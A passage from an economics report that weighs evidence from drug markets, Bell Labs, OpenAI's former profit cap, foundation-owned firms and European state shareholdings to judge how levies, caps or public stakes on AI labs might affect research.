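As customers aged, companies introduced more new drugs in the categories whose potential markets grew. A 1% increase in a category's potential market led to about 4% more new non-generic drugs, and to 4–6% more drugs with an active ingredient never sold before in the United States. Companies also seemed to respond to population changes 10 to 20 years in advance.

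*Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2014) found a much weaker response. The study used sales data from 14 countries for 1997 to 2007 and measured innovation by counting drugs with new active ingredients. It used population, national income and deaths from each type of disease to separate the effect of demand on innovation from the effect of innovation on sales. Its preferred elasticity was 0.23, meaning that 1% more revenue leads to about 0.23% more new drugs. At that rate, one more new drug requires an extra $2.5 billion in revenue over its lifetime, or about $203 million a year for 20 years.

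That is roughly what the industry's costs suggest. Dubois and colleagues cite studies that estimate the cost of developing a drug, including failures, at $800 million to $1 billion. Manufacturing, distribution and marketing take about half of revenue, so a new drug needs $1.6–2 billion in sales to break even.

Dubois and colleagues compare their elasticity of 0.23 with Acemoglu and Linn's 4 and describe the gap as more than an order of magnitude. However, the two numbers are not directly comparable, because Acemoglu and Linn's measures the response to potential market size rather than actual sales. They point out that when the potential market grew by 1%, actual sales grew by about 4%. Each 4% increase in drugs therefore corresponds to a 4% increase in sales, an elasticity of about 1, and the same conversion puts their figure for new active ingredients at 1 to 1.5. The remaining gap of about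 four- to sixfold is still large, but much easier to explain.

The two studies' results probably differ partly because Acemoglu and Linn mainly studied the American market, where companies earn higher margins, and because their data start earlier. Dubois and colleagues think drug discovery may have become harder since then, because companies have already found many of the easier drugs and regulators demand more expensive trials. Competition also matters, because each new drug takes customers from the others and pushes prices down. In the simplest version of Dubois and colleagues' model, a market with four times as much demand supports only twice as many drugs.

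The 0.23 estimate depends heavily on how it is calculated. Dubois and colleagues reached it by letting the response differ between types of drug and taking the average. When they assumed that every type responds equally, their preferred method gave about 0.10, and the estimates across all their methods ranged from 0.03 to 0.32. Most of the earlier studies of new drugs that they reviewed had found values near 0.5.

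Changes in profits may affect research spending more than research results. In 2006, Medicare, the American public health insurer for older and disabled people, began to cover prescription drugs. A study that Dubois and colleagues reviewed found that a 1% larger market then led to 2.8% more early-stage clinical trials. If many of the additional trials failed or duplicated each other, the number of useful new drugs would have grown much less. A levy on AI labs could similarly reduce spending more than it slows progress.

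The basic science behind the drugs did not seem to respond. Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins, in *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry*, found no causal relationship between market size and biomedical research in the decade after the same Medicare expansion. Governments and universities pay for much of that research, and their budgets don't depend on drug sales. Private companies do most frontier AI research, so it would probably respond more like clinical trials than academic biology.

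### Britain's profit limit and Medicare's negotiations

From 1957, the British government and the drug industry ran a voluntary scheme that limited companies' profits from selling branded medicines to the National Health Service. The 2005 version set a target return of 21% a year on the capital a company used for that business. A company that earned more than 1.4 times the target, or 29.4%, had to repay the excess or cut its prices. Companies could count research spending as a cost, up to a certain fraction of their sales.

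Britain remained a major centre of drug research throughout. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Britain buys only a few per cent of the world's medicines. A company that developed a successful drug there made most of its money abroad, where the limit did not apply. In 2007 the Office of Fair Trading, then Britain's competition regulator, recommended replacing the scheme with prices based on how much each medicine helped patients. It wanted to give companies more reason to work on the drugs patients needed most, which a limit on a company's total return did not do.

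The American case is larger because the United States is the drug industry's most important market. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 allows Medicare to negotiate the prices of some of the drugs it spends the most on. A negotiated price can take effect nine years after approval for a chemical drug, usually a pill, and 13 years after approval for a biological drug.

The nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office predicted in 2022 that the law would prevent about 13 of 1,300 new drugs over 30 years: one in the first decade, five in the second and seven in the third. The predicted effect starts small because companies have already paid for most of the research on drugs that are close to approval.

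Tomas Philipson and Troy Durie, of the University of Chicago, had predicted a far greater loss from an earlier version of the bill, with 135 fewer drugs by 2039. That is roughly one in six, given the Budget Office's baseline of about 43 new drugs a year. Companies' expected returns would have to fall by more than half to cause that loss at an elasticity of 0.23, but by only 17% at an elasticity of 1. The Budget Office's predicted loss of 1% would require a fall of about 4% at the lower elasticity and 1% at the higher one. Much of the dispute about the law therefore comes from the same disagreement about elasticity that divides Dubois and colleagues from Acemoglu and Linn. There is also disagreement about how much revenue the negotiations would take.

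Studies of market size may also understate the damage from price cuts. Suppose a drug brings in $2 billion a year and costs $1 billion to make and sell. If it loses 10% of its patients, revenue and costs both fall, and the company's margin shrinks by about $100 million. If the government instead cuts the price by 10%, costs stay the same and the margin shrinks by $200 million.

Critics of the Budget Office add that it counted only new drugs. Companies also run trials of approved drugs against other diseases, and the law gives them fewer years at full price to recover the cost. In 2025, Zheng, Patterson and Campbell of the National Pharmaceutical Council, a research group that drug companies fund, reported in *The Inflation Reduction Act and Drug Development* that companies were starting over a third fewer of these trials each month than before the law. The law may not explain the whole fall,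 because interest rates also rose steeply in 2022 and made all long-term research more expensive.

The effect on new drugs will take much longer to appear. The first negotiated prices, for ten drugs, took effect only in January 2026, and Acemoglu and Linn put the usual gap between research and approval at 10 to 15 years. Most drugs approved in 2026 come from decisions companies made before the law existed.

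### Bell Labs under a profit limit

For most of the twentieth century, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) and its subsidiaries, known as the Bell System, ran nearly the whole American telephone network. Private shareholders owned the Bell System, and public regulators limited its profits. It produced the transistor, information theory, the solar cell and the laser. In 1950, its research arm, Bell Labs, employed 6,000 people, including four future winners of the Nobel Prize in physics.

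The regulators used rate-of-return regulation, which sets prices so that a company recovers its costs and earns a fixed return on its investment. The basic formula is *R* = *C* + *sB*, where *R* is the revenue the company may collect, *C* is its operating costs (including taxes and the wear on its equipment), *B* is the value of the capital it has invested, and *s* is the rate of return regulators allow.

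Suppose a telephone company has $4 billion in operating costs and $10 billion of capital, on which regulators let it earn 8%. It can charge its customers $4.8 billion and keep $800 million as profit. If it spends another $100 million on research, and the regulators accept this as a reasonable cost, it can charge $4.9 billion, but its profit is still $800 million. If the research later saves $300 million a year, the company's owners keep the savings until the next review. The regulators then reduce what the company can charge by $300 million a year, so most of the gain goes to the customers, who paid for the research.

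The owners of such a company have little to lose from a failed experiment and little to gain from a successful one, so the formula explains why research was cheap for them but not why they would do it. Bell's managers may have wanted to improve the network, please regulators and the military, or employ the best scientists in the country, and the formula let them do so at their customers' expense.

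Regulation of this kind can also lead to waste. In *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (1962), the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that if the allowed return *s* is higher than the cost of capital *r*, a company has reason to use too much capital, because each additional dollar of equipment increases the profit it may earn. In their model, the company will buy machines to do work that people could do more cheaply. It behaves as if capital cost only *r* − *λ*(*s* − *r*)/(1 − *λ*), where *λ*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how tightly the profit limit binds. If capital costs 6%, the allowed return is 8% and *λ* is 0.5, the company chooses its equipment as though capital cost 4%.

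Researchers' salaries are not capital, so this bias would not have given Bell a direct reason to hire scientists, but it might have led Bell to favor inventions that needed a lot of new equipment.

The formula works only if customers have to pay the higher price, and Bell's customers had little choice. In 1956, AT&T owned or controlled 98% of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of the local ones, and its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, made more than 90% of the equipment, according to Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*. Bell was also so large and varied that almost any discovery might be useful to some part of it, so investing in basic science was more reasonable for Bell than it would have been for a smaller firm.

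Bell nevertheless spent only a small part of its income on research, about 2–3% of the whole system's revenue from 1966 to 1982. AT&T's annual reports give an even lower figure, about 0.5% from 1949 to 1960, but this probably leaves out part of the system, because in 1960 it would have amounted to about $3,000 for each of the 12,000 people at Bell Labs, too little to cover their pay. Bell Labs grew to 15,000 staff by 1965, mainly because telephone revenue rose from $3.2 billion in 1950 to $11 billion in 1965. It also received money for a great deal of military work.

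### Two shocks to the telephone monopoly

In 1949 the government sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric. The Department of Defense, which relied on Bell Labs, lobbied against a break-up, and the case ended in 1956 with a milder settlement. Bell had to license its 7,820 existing patents to almost anyone for free, but it could charge a reasonable fee for later ones. It also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications.

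Watzinger and colleagues compared Bell's patents with others of the same age and technical field that had been cited equally often before the lawsuit. After the settlement, other companies cited Bell's patents 17% more than they otherwise would have. The increase was 32% among individuals and small, young companies, and about 6% among the rest. Companies that already had their own licensing deals with Bell did not start citing its patents more, which makes it less likely that the increase came from growing interest in Bell's fields.

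Bell itself patented only slightly less in total than Watzinger and colleagues would have expected from the growth of other companies in the same fields. It built somewhat less on its own earlier patents, and its research moved towards telecommunications, the only business it still had.

The settlement took away Bell's returns on research it had already paid for and largely spared its future research. In this respect it resembled a one-time levy on a lab's existing shares. In theory, such a levy should not reduce later research, and Bell's output did stay steady afterwards. But Bell still had reliable telephone revenue. A company that depended on income from its patents, or that feared a second seizure, might have reacted very differently.

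Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in innovation within telecommunications after the settlement. Anyone could now use Bell's inventions, but the telephone monopoly that paid for Bell Labs still kept other inventors out, because it bought its equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by other firms.

The government sued again in 1974 and this time won a break-up. In January 1984, Bell's local telephone companies became seven independent firms, free to buy equipment from anyone. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, compared patents in technologies where Bell had been active with patents in similar technologies where it had not. In Bell's technologies, American inventors filed 19% more patents a year than they would have without the break-up (margin of error 7% to 31%). They also explored a wider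 range of technical approaches.

Watzinger and Schnitzer estimate that Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year, or 24% fewer, than they would have without the break-up. The number of the successors' most important inventions did not fall. The field as a whole produced 1,065 more patents a year after subtracting Bell's losses, so other inventors gained about eleven patents for each one Bell lost. Research spending in the telecommunications industry also rose, which suggests that companies were not merely patenting a larger share of the same work.

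The end of a profit limit cannot explain all of this, because the local companies remained regulated and the main change was that Bell's rivals could now reach its customers. The study also covers only the years to 1990, and basic research can take longer to pay off. Even so, the arrangement that kept Bell Labs well funded seems to have held back the rest of American telephone research.

### Without guaranteed returns or captive customers

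A lab with a limit on its profits would differ from Bell because nobody would guarantee its costs. Suppose a $10 billion research project has an even chance of returning $32 billion or nothing, and the government limits the return on successful projects to 10%. Investors would then have an even chance of receiving $11 billion or nothing. That is worth $5.5 billion on average, so they would refuse to fund the project. Under the same limit, Bell could have kept the research going because it could charge the $10 billion to its customers whether or not the project succeeded.

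A government could promise labs a fixed return, but it could not easily make their customers pay for it, because a lab that raised its prices to cover a failed training run would lose business to its rivals. Either taxpayers would have to cover the difference or the government would have to protect the lab from competition, which would have the drawbacks that the Bell break-up exposed. The lab would also share Bell's bias towards capital spending, which Averch and Johnson described, but would favour data centres instead of telephone equipment. Frontier research needs a lot of computing power, so some of the excess spending might even speed it up, though at great expense.

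None of the proposals for public stakes includes such a guarantee, so the drug industry is a better guide than the telephone industry. When a drug's potential market shrinks, the company still pays the full cost of the research but expects to earn less if the drug succeeds. The Sanders bill would put investors who buy new shares in a lab in the same position. The corporate tax estimates better fit a profit-sharing requirement that lets a lab deduct its research costs.

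| Source of the elasticity | Elasticity | Fall in output if investors keep 5% less | Fall in output if investors keep 50% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs, Dubois and colleagues | 0.23 | 1.2% | 15% |
| Patents by company inventors, Akcigit and colleagues | 0.49 | 2.5% | 29% |
| New drugs, Acemoglu and Linn, converted to actual sales | 1 | 5% | 50% |

The right-hand column is much less certain than the other one because none of these studies observed a change close to 50%. AI labs also differ from drug companies in ways that could raise or lower the numbers. A patent protects a drug from copies for years, while a lab's best model may lead its rivals by only a few months, so investors may have less profit to spare. But several labs are doing very similar research at the same time, so if a levy stopped some of the duplicated work, progress would fall by less than spending.

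The 5% column applies to a levy on every new share issue. It does not apply to a single donation, such as the one reported for OpenAI, because that would not reduce the next investors' share of the gains.

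## What did OpenAI's profit cap do, and how do foundation-owned firms compare?

A profit cap takes nothing until investors have received a fixed multiple of their money and everything after that, whereas a levy takes the same fraction of every gain. Estimates from taxes and drug markets are therefore a poor guide to caps, because they measure how research responds when all rewards shrink together. The closest case is OpenAI, which limited its investors' returns from 2019 to 2025. Companies controlled by charitable foundations are a useful second comparison because their profits are not capped, but their main owner has no shareholders of its own to enrich.

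### How a cap changes a bet

Suppose investors put in *I*, their share of the project turns out to be worth *X*, and the cap is *m* times their investment. They receive the smaller of *X* and *mI*, so their expected payoff is E[min(*X*, *mI*)], where E means the average over all outcomes, weighted by probability.

A profit cap matters little for a project with modest, likely returns, but a lot for one whose value lies almost entirely in a rare success. The table compares two projects that each cost $1, ignoring for now how long investors have to wait.

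| Possible return | Worth on average | After a 50% levy | With a 100-times cap | With a 50-times cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of $2 | $1.60 | $0.80 | $1.60 | $1.60 |
| 1% chance of $500 | $5.00 | $2.50 | $1.00 | $0.50 |

The levy stops only the safer project, while the caps stop only the long shot. On average, investors in the long shot just break even with a 100-times cap and lose half their money with a 50-times cap.

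If success would pay more than the cap and failure pays nothing, investors receive *m* times their investment with probability *p*, so they break even only when *p* is at least 1/*m*. They need at least a 1 in 100 chance of success under a cap of 100 times, and 1 in 6 under a cap of six times. A lab can therefore lower the cap for later investors as its research becomes more likely to succeed.

Founders can sometimes make up for a cap by selling a bigger share. Suppose a company needs $1 billion and has a 50% chance of ending up worthless, a 40% chance of being worth $10 billion and a 10% chance of being worth $100 billion. Without a cap, investors break even if they get about 7% of the company. With a cap of four times their money they need 15%, because in the best case they collect only $4 billion instead of $15 billion. The bigger share makes up the difference by giving investors more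 of the $10 billion outcome, which leaves the founders with less of it. Selling a bigger share does not help the long shot in the table, because it has no moderate outcome to share.

### OpenAI under the cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. According to *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024), which the company published when it wanted to change its structure, it raised $137 million in cash donations, plus free and discounted computing. By 2019 it thought it would need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which was more than donors would provide. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

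In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company controlled by its nonprofit. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and any profit beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. Employees' equity was also capped. OpenAI negotiated each investor's cap separately and expected to offer lower multiples as it made progress.

OpenAI's first-round cap of 100 times the money invested was a real limit, because the company hoped to build something worth far more than any existing company. A speaker on *Profit or Purpose?*, a Chicago Booth podcast episode about OpenAI, described the cap as "almost infinite return", which is fair for most investments.

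The first round raised just over $100 million. Microsoft invested $1 billion separately a few months later. Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps. Microsoft's terms became public through a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an early donor, accused OpenAI of betraying its founding purpose. The figures below come from Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an anonymous summary of the court filings.

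| Year | Microsoft invested | Most it could receive | Multiple | Chance of full payment needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 | 5% |
| 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 | 17% |
| 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion | 6 | 17% |

The $92 billion total matches the target reported in Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026), which cites Microsoft's planning documents. The multiple of six also fits Sam Altman's 2021 remark that the cap was "single digits now", quoted in the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*.

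The last column assumes that each investment pays either its full cap or nothing, and it ignores the wait for payment, which makes the terms look better than they were. If Microsoft required a return of 15% a year and expected to wait ten years, it needed about four dollars back for each dollar invested. With a six-times cap, it then needed about a two-in-three chance of full payment.

The 2023 agreement dealt with this by raising the target by 20% a year from 2025. After eight increases, a cap of six times would become nearly 26 times, and the chance Microsoft needed would fall back to about 16%. The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say over Sam Altman* reports that the first investors' 100-times cap was also due to rise by 20% a year, which would have taken it past 600 times after ten increases. OpenAI had thus agreed to loosen the cap well before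 abolishing it.

### Did the cap hold research back?

Under the cap, OpenAI launched its first product, then ChatGPT in 2022 and its o-series reasoning models in 2024. Microsoft alone invested about $13 billion, which was more than the total OpenAI had expected in 2019 to need and nearly a hundred times its cash donations. At these levels, the cap didn't keep OpenAI away from the frontier.

Microsoft's willingness to invest is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because the cap applied only to its share of OpenAI's profits. Microsoft also earned uncapped income from supplying OpenAI's computing power and from its exclusive rights to sell OpenAI's technology, which it built into products such as Copilot. A pension fund would have had only the capped share, so it might have refused the same terms.

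By December 2024, OpenAI was arguing that the structure no longer worked. Large companies were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, and OpenAI wrote that investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". This is not a neutral assessment, because OpenAI's staff and backers held capped shares and stood to gain from removing the limit. The terms investors set are better evidence. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reports that the Japanese investor SoftBank approved $22.5 billion for OpenAI on condition that OpenAI finished the restructuring.

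OpenAI then raised $122 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of about $852 billion, according to Blockport's *Nadella*. That round was more than nine times everything Microsoft had invested in OpenAI by early 2023. The end of the cap probably explains only part of the increase, because investors were also putting large sums into other AI companies, and OpenAI had a much larger business by then.

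It is also unclear whether investors objected to the cap or to the complicated structure around it. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* argues that it was the cap, because investors who pushed to remove it presumably thought OpenAI might become valuable enough for it to cost them money. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that they would have refused to invest under a higher cap. Someone who bought shares at a $500 billion valuation with a six-times cap would lose nothing to the cap until OpenAI was worth at least $3 trillion.

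Altman gave a different reason in a letter to employees that OpenAI (2025) published in May. He wrote that the capped structure made sense when one AGI effort seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Competition makes a voluntary cap harder to keep, because investors who dislike it can buy uncapped shares in a rival. A law capping returns at every American lab would remove that option, though investors could still put their money abroad or in other industries. OpenAI's trouble with its own cap is therefore only partial evidence about a cap on all labs.

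The two readings of this history are compatible. Investors may have accepted the cap when OpenAI needed $10 billion and few other labs were competing for money, then objected when it needed $100 billion and many labs were competing. But "unworkable" is too strong, because nobody outside the negotiations knows how much OpenAI could have raised with a higher cap.

One company's history also can't show how much funding OpenAI lost because of the cap. Google DeepMind and Anthropic had no such cap, but they also differed from OpenAI in their founders, investors and starting dates. Even if OpenAI would have raised a quarter more without the cap, its record might look much the same. Its history shows that a lab can do frontier research for several years under a cap, but it can't yield elasticities like those estimated for the drug industry.

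### What the nonprofit gave up

The caps ended on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as its shareholders' interests. All its owners now hold ordinary stock. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26%, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received roughly 27%, and employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%. OpenAI (2025) valued Microsoft's stake at about $135 billion and said it would have been 32.5% without the latest funding rounds.

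The Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. That would require growth of about 17% a year. The warrant preserves a little of the old idea that the nonprofit should benefit most from an extreme success.

Whether the exchange was fair depends on what the old claim was worth. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, told the court that under the 2023 terms OpenAI had to make $275 billion before any excess went to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's share of that first $275 billion was only $6.08 billion (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). If someone had bought OpenAI for $500 billion on those terms, the nonprofit would have received about $231 billion, far more than the $130 billion in stock it received in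 the exchange.

The difference grows with the company's value. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this case in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, using a similar estimate of the total cap ($272 billion) and a possible stock-market value of $1 trillion.

The annual increases weaken the criticism. If the whole $275 billion had grown by 20% a year and the company's value by 10%, the investors' and employees' claims would have equalled the company's whole value within seven years. The nonprofit would have done better under the old terms if OpenAI had grown very fast or paid its investors off early, and worse if it had grown steadily. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, emphasises timing instead, writing that the nonprofit now has a route to large resources before AGI arrives. The Foundation has been slow to use them.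 It gave about $41 million in grants in 2025 and held shares and share rights worth about $167 billion at the end of that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

A government choosing between a cap and a share would face the same trade-off. The 5% stake that OpenAI has reportedly offered would be worth something at any valuation, whereas under the 2023 terms the public's claim would have been worth little unless the company could make more than $275 billion.

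In May 2026 the jury in Musk's lawsuit found that he had sued too late, and it did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026). The attorneys general of California and Delaware had approved the restructuring. The cap lasted six years and ended before OpenAI had made enough money for any excess to reach the nonprofit. The company and its investors renegotiated the cap once profits above it looked realistic. The possibility of such renegotiation is a serious weakness in any voluntary cap, including the Windfall Clause.

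### Companies with a foundation in charge

Foundations have controlled some large European companies for generations. Outside shareholders own most of the stock in Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the diabetes drug Ozempic, but the Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of the capital and 77% of the votes through a holding company. The Carl Zeiss Foundation owns all of Zeiss, the German optics company. At Bosch, the German engineering group, a charitable foundation owns about 94% of the capital but has no voting rights. A separate trust holds almost all the votes.

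None of these companies caps its shareholders' returns. An investor who buys shares in Novo Nordisk gets a full proportional share of any gain. Foundation-owned companies can show whether research suffers when the controlling owner has no personal fortune at stake, which is also true of a public fund, but they can't show what happens when new investors keep less of the gain.

Thomsen and Rose (2004), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed no worse than others. Economists had reason to expect them to do worse, because nobody at a foundation gets rich if the company does well, nobody can sell the foundation, and a hostile bidder cannot buy control of the company to replace lazy managers.

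*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compares the time horizons of Danish foundation-owned companies with those of companies that have other kinds of owner. The foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often, survived longer, and scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment. They also tended to be cautious about debt, which makes sense when a foundation has most of its wealth in one company and often a duty to preserve it.

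These results do not prove that foundations cause stability. Founders usually give a foundation a company that has already succeeded, often because they are old and have no suitable heir. For example, if half of all companies fail in their first 20 years and a quarter of the survivors fail in the next 20, then 37.5% of all companies reach age 40. If founders donate companies only at age 20, 75% of the donated companies reach age 40, even if foundations make no difference. Comparing companies of the same age removes this distortion, but founders who create foundations may still have built unusually strong companies or cared more about the distant future to begin with.

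There is less evidence on research spending, because studies of foundation-owned companies focus on profits, stability and survival. Novo Nordisk also does so much of the research at Denmark's foundation-owned companies that any total for them largely reflects that one firm. Novo Nordisk spent about 17% of its sales on research and development in 2024, while Zeiss spends around 15% and Bosch around 8%. Several of Novo Nordisk's big competitors spend more than a fifth of their sales. These figures show that foundation-owned companies can spend heavily on research, but not that they spend more than they would under private owners.

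Zeiss is the closest of the three to a frontier lab. It makes the mirrors for the machines that the Dutch company ASML builds to print the most advanced computer chips. The next generation of those machines needed expensive new optics. ASML badly needed them, so it shared the cost, much as Microsoft did at OpenAI. In 2016 it agreed to pay €1 billion for 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary responsible for the optics, and to contribute about €760 million more towards research and equipment, while the foundation kept control.

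The OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of OpenAI's capital, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation holds 28% of Novo Nordisk's. Both have far more power than stakes of that size would normally give them. The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company. But when the restructuring closed, all but one of the Foundation's own directors also sat on the company's board, and one of those was due to leave that board within a year. Luciano-Adams reported that Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, asked whether the nonprofit really controlled the company "or is it vice versa?"

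Hansmann and Thomsen's *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021) found that among 113 Danish companies between 2003 and 2008, those whose foundations kept more distance from the company's management performed better financially. Hansmann and Thomsen think distance makes a foundation's board act more like an outside owner, who judges the company by its results. But the causation may run the other way, because well-run companies may find it easier to keep the foundation's board separate from their own. The study also measured profitability, not research.

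The more important difference between these companies and an AI lab is how they fund research. Bosch, Zeiss and Novo Nordisk pay for most of their research from profits, so their owners can be patient and rarely need outside capital. OpenAI has had to raise more money every few years, and new investors could set conditions at each round, regardless of who appointed the board.

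## Do state-owned companies do less research, or worse research?

As with a charitable foundation, nobody in charge of a government gets rich if a company it owns does well. But unlike a foundation, a government can use tax money to rescue a failing company, and its leaders have to win elections. Economists have compared research at companies with and without the state as an owner in many countries. Some studies look only at state-owned enterprises, in which the state holds a controlling share. Others include companies in which it holds just a few per cent.

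These studies measure research in three ways, and a company can do well on one measure and badly on another. The simplest is spending on research and development (R&D), often divided by sales or assets to give R&D intensity. The second is the output from that spending, usually counted in patents. The third is the value of the results, either to the company, whose share price may rise on news of a patent, or to other inventors, who may cite the patent in their own.

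### Rescues, weak incentives and patience

The best-known problem of state firms is the soft budget constraint, a term the Hungarian economist János Kornai coined around 1980. A firm has a soft budget constraint if it expects the state to cover its losses. Suppose a project costs $10 billion and has an even chance of returning $16 billion or nothing. It returns $8 billion on average, so private owners should turn it down. If the state would cover the whole loss, the firm has an even chance of gaining $6 billion or losing nothing, so the project looks attractive. The firm then does more research, but its research is worse because it includes projects that lose money on average.

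A soft budget also makes failing projects hard to stop. Suppose a firm has already spent $8 billion on a failing project, and could finish it for another $3 billion to get something worth $4 billion. Finishing would gain $1 billion from that point, so a government that can always find the money will pay. It ends up with a $4 billion result that cost $11 billion. A private firm often can't raise the last $3 billion, and managers who know this think harder before they start.

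Managers of state firms also tend to gain less from success, since their pay depends less on results. Zhou, Gao and Zhao (2017), in *State Ownership and Firm Innovation in China*, describe two layers of weak supervision. Citizens nominally own the firm but can't control the politicians who act for them, and the politicians may choose managers for loyalty instead of ability. Such managers might avoid risky research or do it carelessly.

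The main reason to expect good results from state ownership is that a government can wait decades for a return. It can also spread its risks over many companies and count benefits to people other than the owners, which Arrow thought private firms would neglect. A state guarantee lets a firm waste money, but it also lets the firm borrow for a promising long shot that a bank would otherwise refuse to fund. State ownership could therefore in theory raise or lower research spending, though there is more reason to expect waste.

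### European companies with a state shareholder

The most detailed European evidence comes from *Government Share Ownership and Innovation* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Wolfe, 2022), which covers 4,246 companies listed on stock exchanges in the European Union, which then included Britain, from 2000 to 2009. The company's own national government held some of the votes in 1,297 of them at some point, but its average stake exceeded half in only 57. The table gives averages from the paper's data, counting each company once per year. The last two rows are ratios of those averages.

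| | No state stake | Minority state stake | Majority state stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations (one company in one year) | 21,097 | 2,649 | 147 |
| Assets | $1.9 billion | $5.8 billion | $10.4 billion |
| R&D spending | $16.4 million | $52.1 million | $47.4 million |
| Patents a year | 7.1 | 16.3 | 12.1 |
| R&D as a share of assets | 0.86% | 0.90% | 0.46% |
| R&D per patent | $2.3 million | $3.2 million | $3.9 million |

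Companies with a minority state stake spent three times as much on research as those with none, but they were also three times as large, so the two groups spent almost the same relative to their assets. Majority state-owned companies spent much less relative to their assets. However, land, buildings and equipment made up more than half of those assets, twice the usual proportion, and companies with so much physical property rarely do much research, whoever owns them.

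Bortolotti and colleagues used a regression to adjust for country, year, industry, company size, profits, debts, and national research grants and tax breaks. After adjustment, companies with a minority state stake spent about 43% more on R&D than private ones (54% if the logarithmic estimate is converted exactly). Majority state-owned companies spent about 7% less than private ones, but this difference is not statistically significant.

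The paper's summary states that majority-owned companies invest less. They do invest less than minority-owned companies, but the evidence that they invest less than private companies is very thin. With only 147 observations, the margin of error for the comparison with private companies runs from about half as much R&D to about three-quarters more.

Another version of the regression lets the effect vary with the size of the stake. Having the state as a shareholder adds 47% to R&D, but each percentage point it owns reduces that figure by 0.8 points, so the advantage disappears at a stake of about 59%. By this estimate, a 5% stake, like the one OpenAI reportedly offered, would go with 43% more R&D, and a 50% stake with only 7% more. The figure for 50% is little better than a guess, though, because the average state stake in the data was about 8%.

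### Elections and cheap loans

Majority state-owned companies should have at least as much access to state money as minority state-owned ones, so Bortolotti and colleagues looked for something that cancelled the benefit, and pointed to scheduled elections. In the year before a scheduled national election, majority state-owned companies spent 42% less on R&D than private companies, but they showed no shortfall in other years. They also did not cut research before snap elections, which politicians have less time to prepare for.

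Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that politicians who have enough votes and need support push companies towards jobs and visible projects. Companies with a minority state stake also spent less on research where politicians appointed the managers of state firms than they did elsewhere, though still more than private companies. Rules on whether those managers could receive performance pay made no difference, which is weak evidence against the theory that state firms neglect research because their managers have weak incentives.

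The election result is the most interesting in the paper but also one of the most fragile. If one year in four precedes an election, the result depends on about 37 observations of majority-owned companies. If it is right, it would matter more in the United States, where voters elect the House of Representatives every two years, so half of all years precede an election.

The higher spending at companies with a minority state stake seems to come from easier credit. It appeared only among companies that would normally struggle to raise money, which the study identified by their small size and young age. In that group, companies with a state stake spent 31% more on R&D than private ones. Loans from state-owned banks were also associated with higher R&D at companies with a state stake, but not at private companies. This supports R Street's prediction that lenders would treat a partly public AI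 lab as a safer borrower, although R Street expected this to have bad results.

An American lab would probably not benefit as much. The United States has no large state-owned commercial banks, and the independent labs are young but not small. A donated stake would bring in no cash, so any help would have to come from lenders who expected the government to rescue the lab.

### What the extra money bought

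Companies with a state stake spent about 40% more on R&D than private companies but got no more patents after the usual adjustments. Before any adjustment, they spent $3.23 million on R&D per patent, about 40% more than the $2.33 million at private companies. Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that the additional spending was largely wasteful.

State ownership may not explain all of that gap. Companies usually do their most promising research first, so additional spending produces less. The average company with a state stake spent 3.2 times as much on R&D as the average private one and got 2.3 times as many patents. A private company that spent 3.2 times as much would get about the same result if each 1% increase in R&D produced roughly 0.7% more patents. To account for this, Bortolotti and colleagues also compared companies that spent the same amount. Those with a state stake still got fewer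 patents, but the evidence was weak, since chance alone could produce such a gap nearly one time in ten.

An earlier version of the paper, *Innovation at State-Owned Enterprises* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Wolfe, 2019), used the same companies and years to estimate how much investors thought each patent would earn. It measured how the company's share price moved when news of the patent came out, and multiplied that movement by the company's market value. The average was $23.4 million for private companies and $8 million for companies with a state stake, though the second figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

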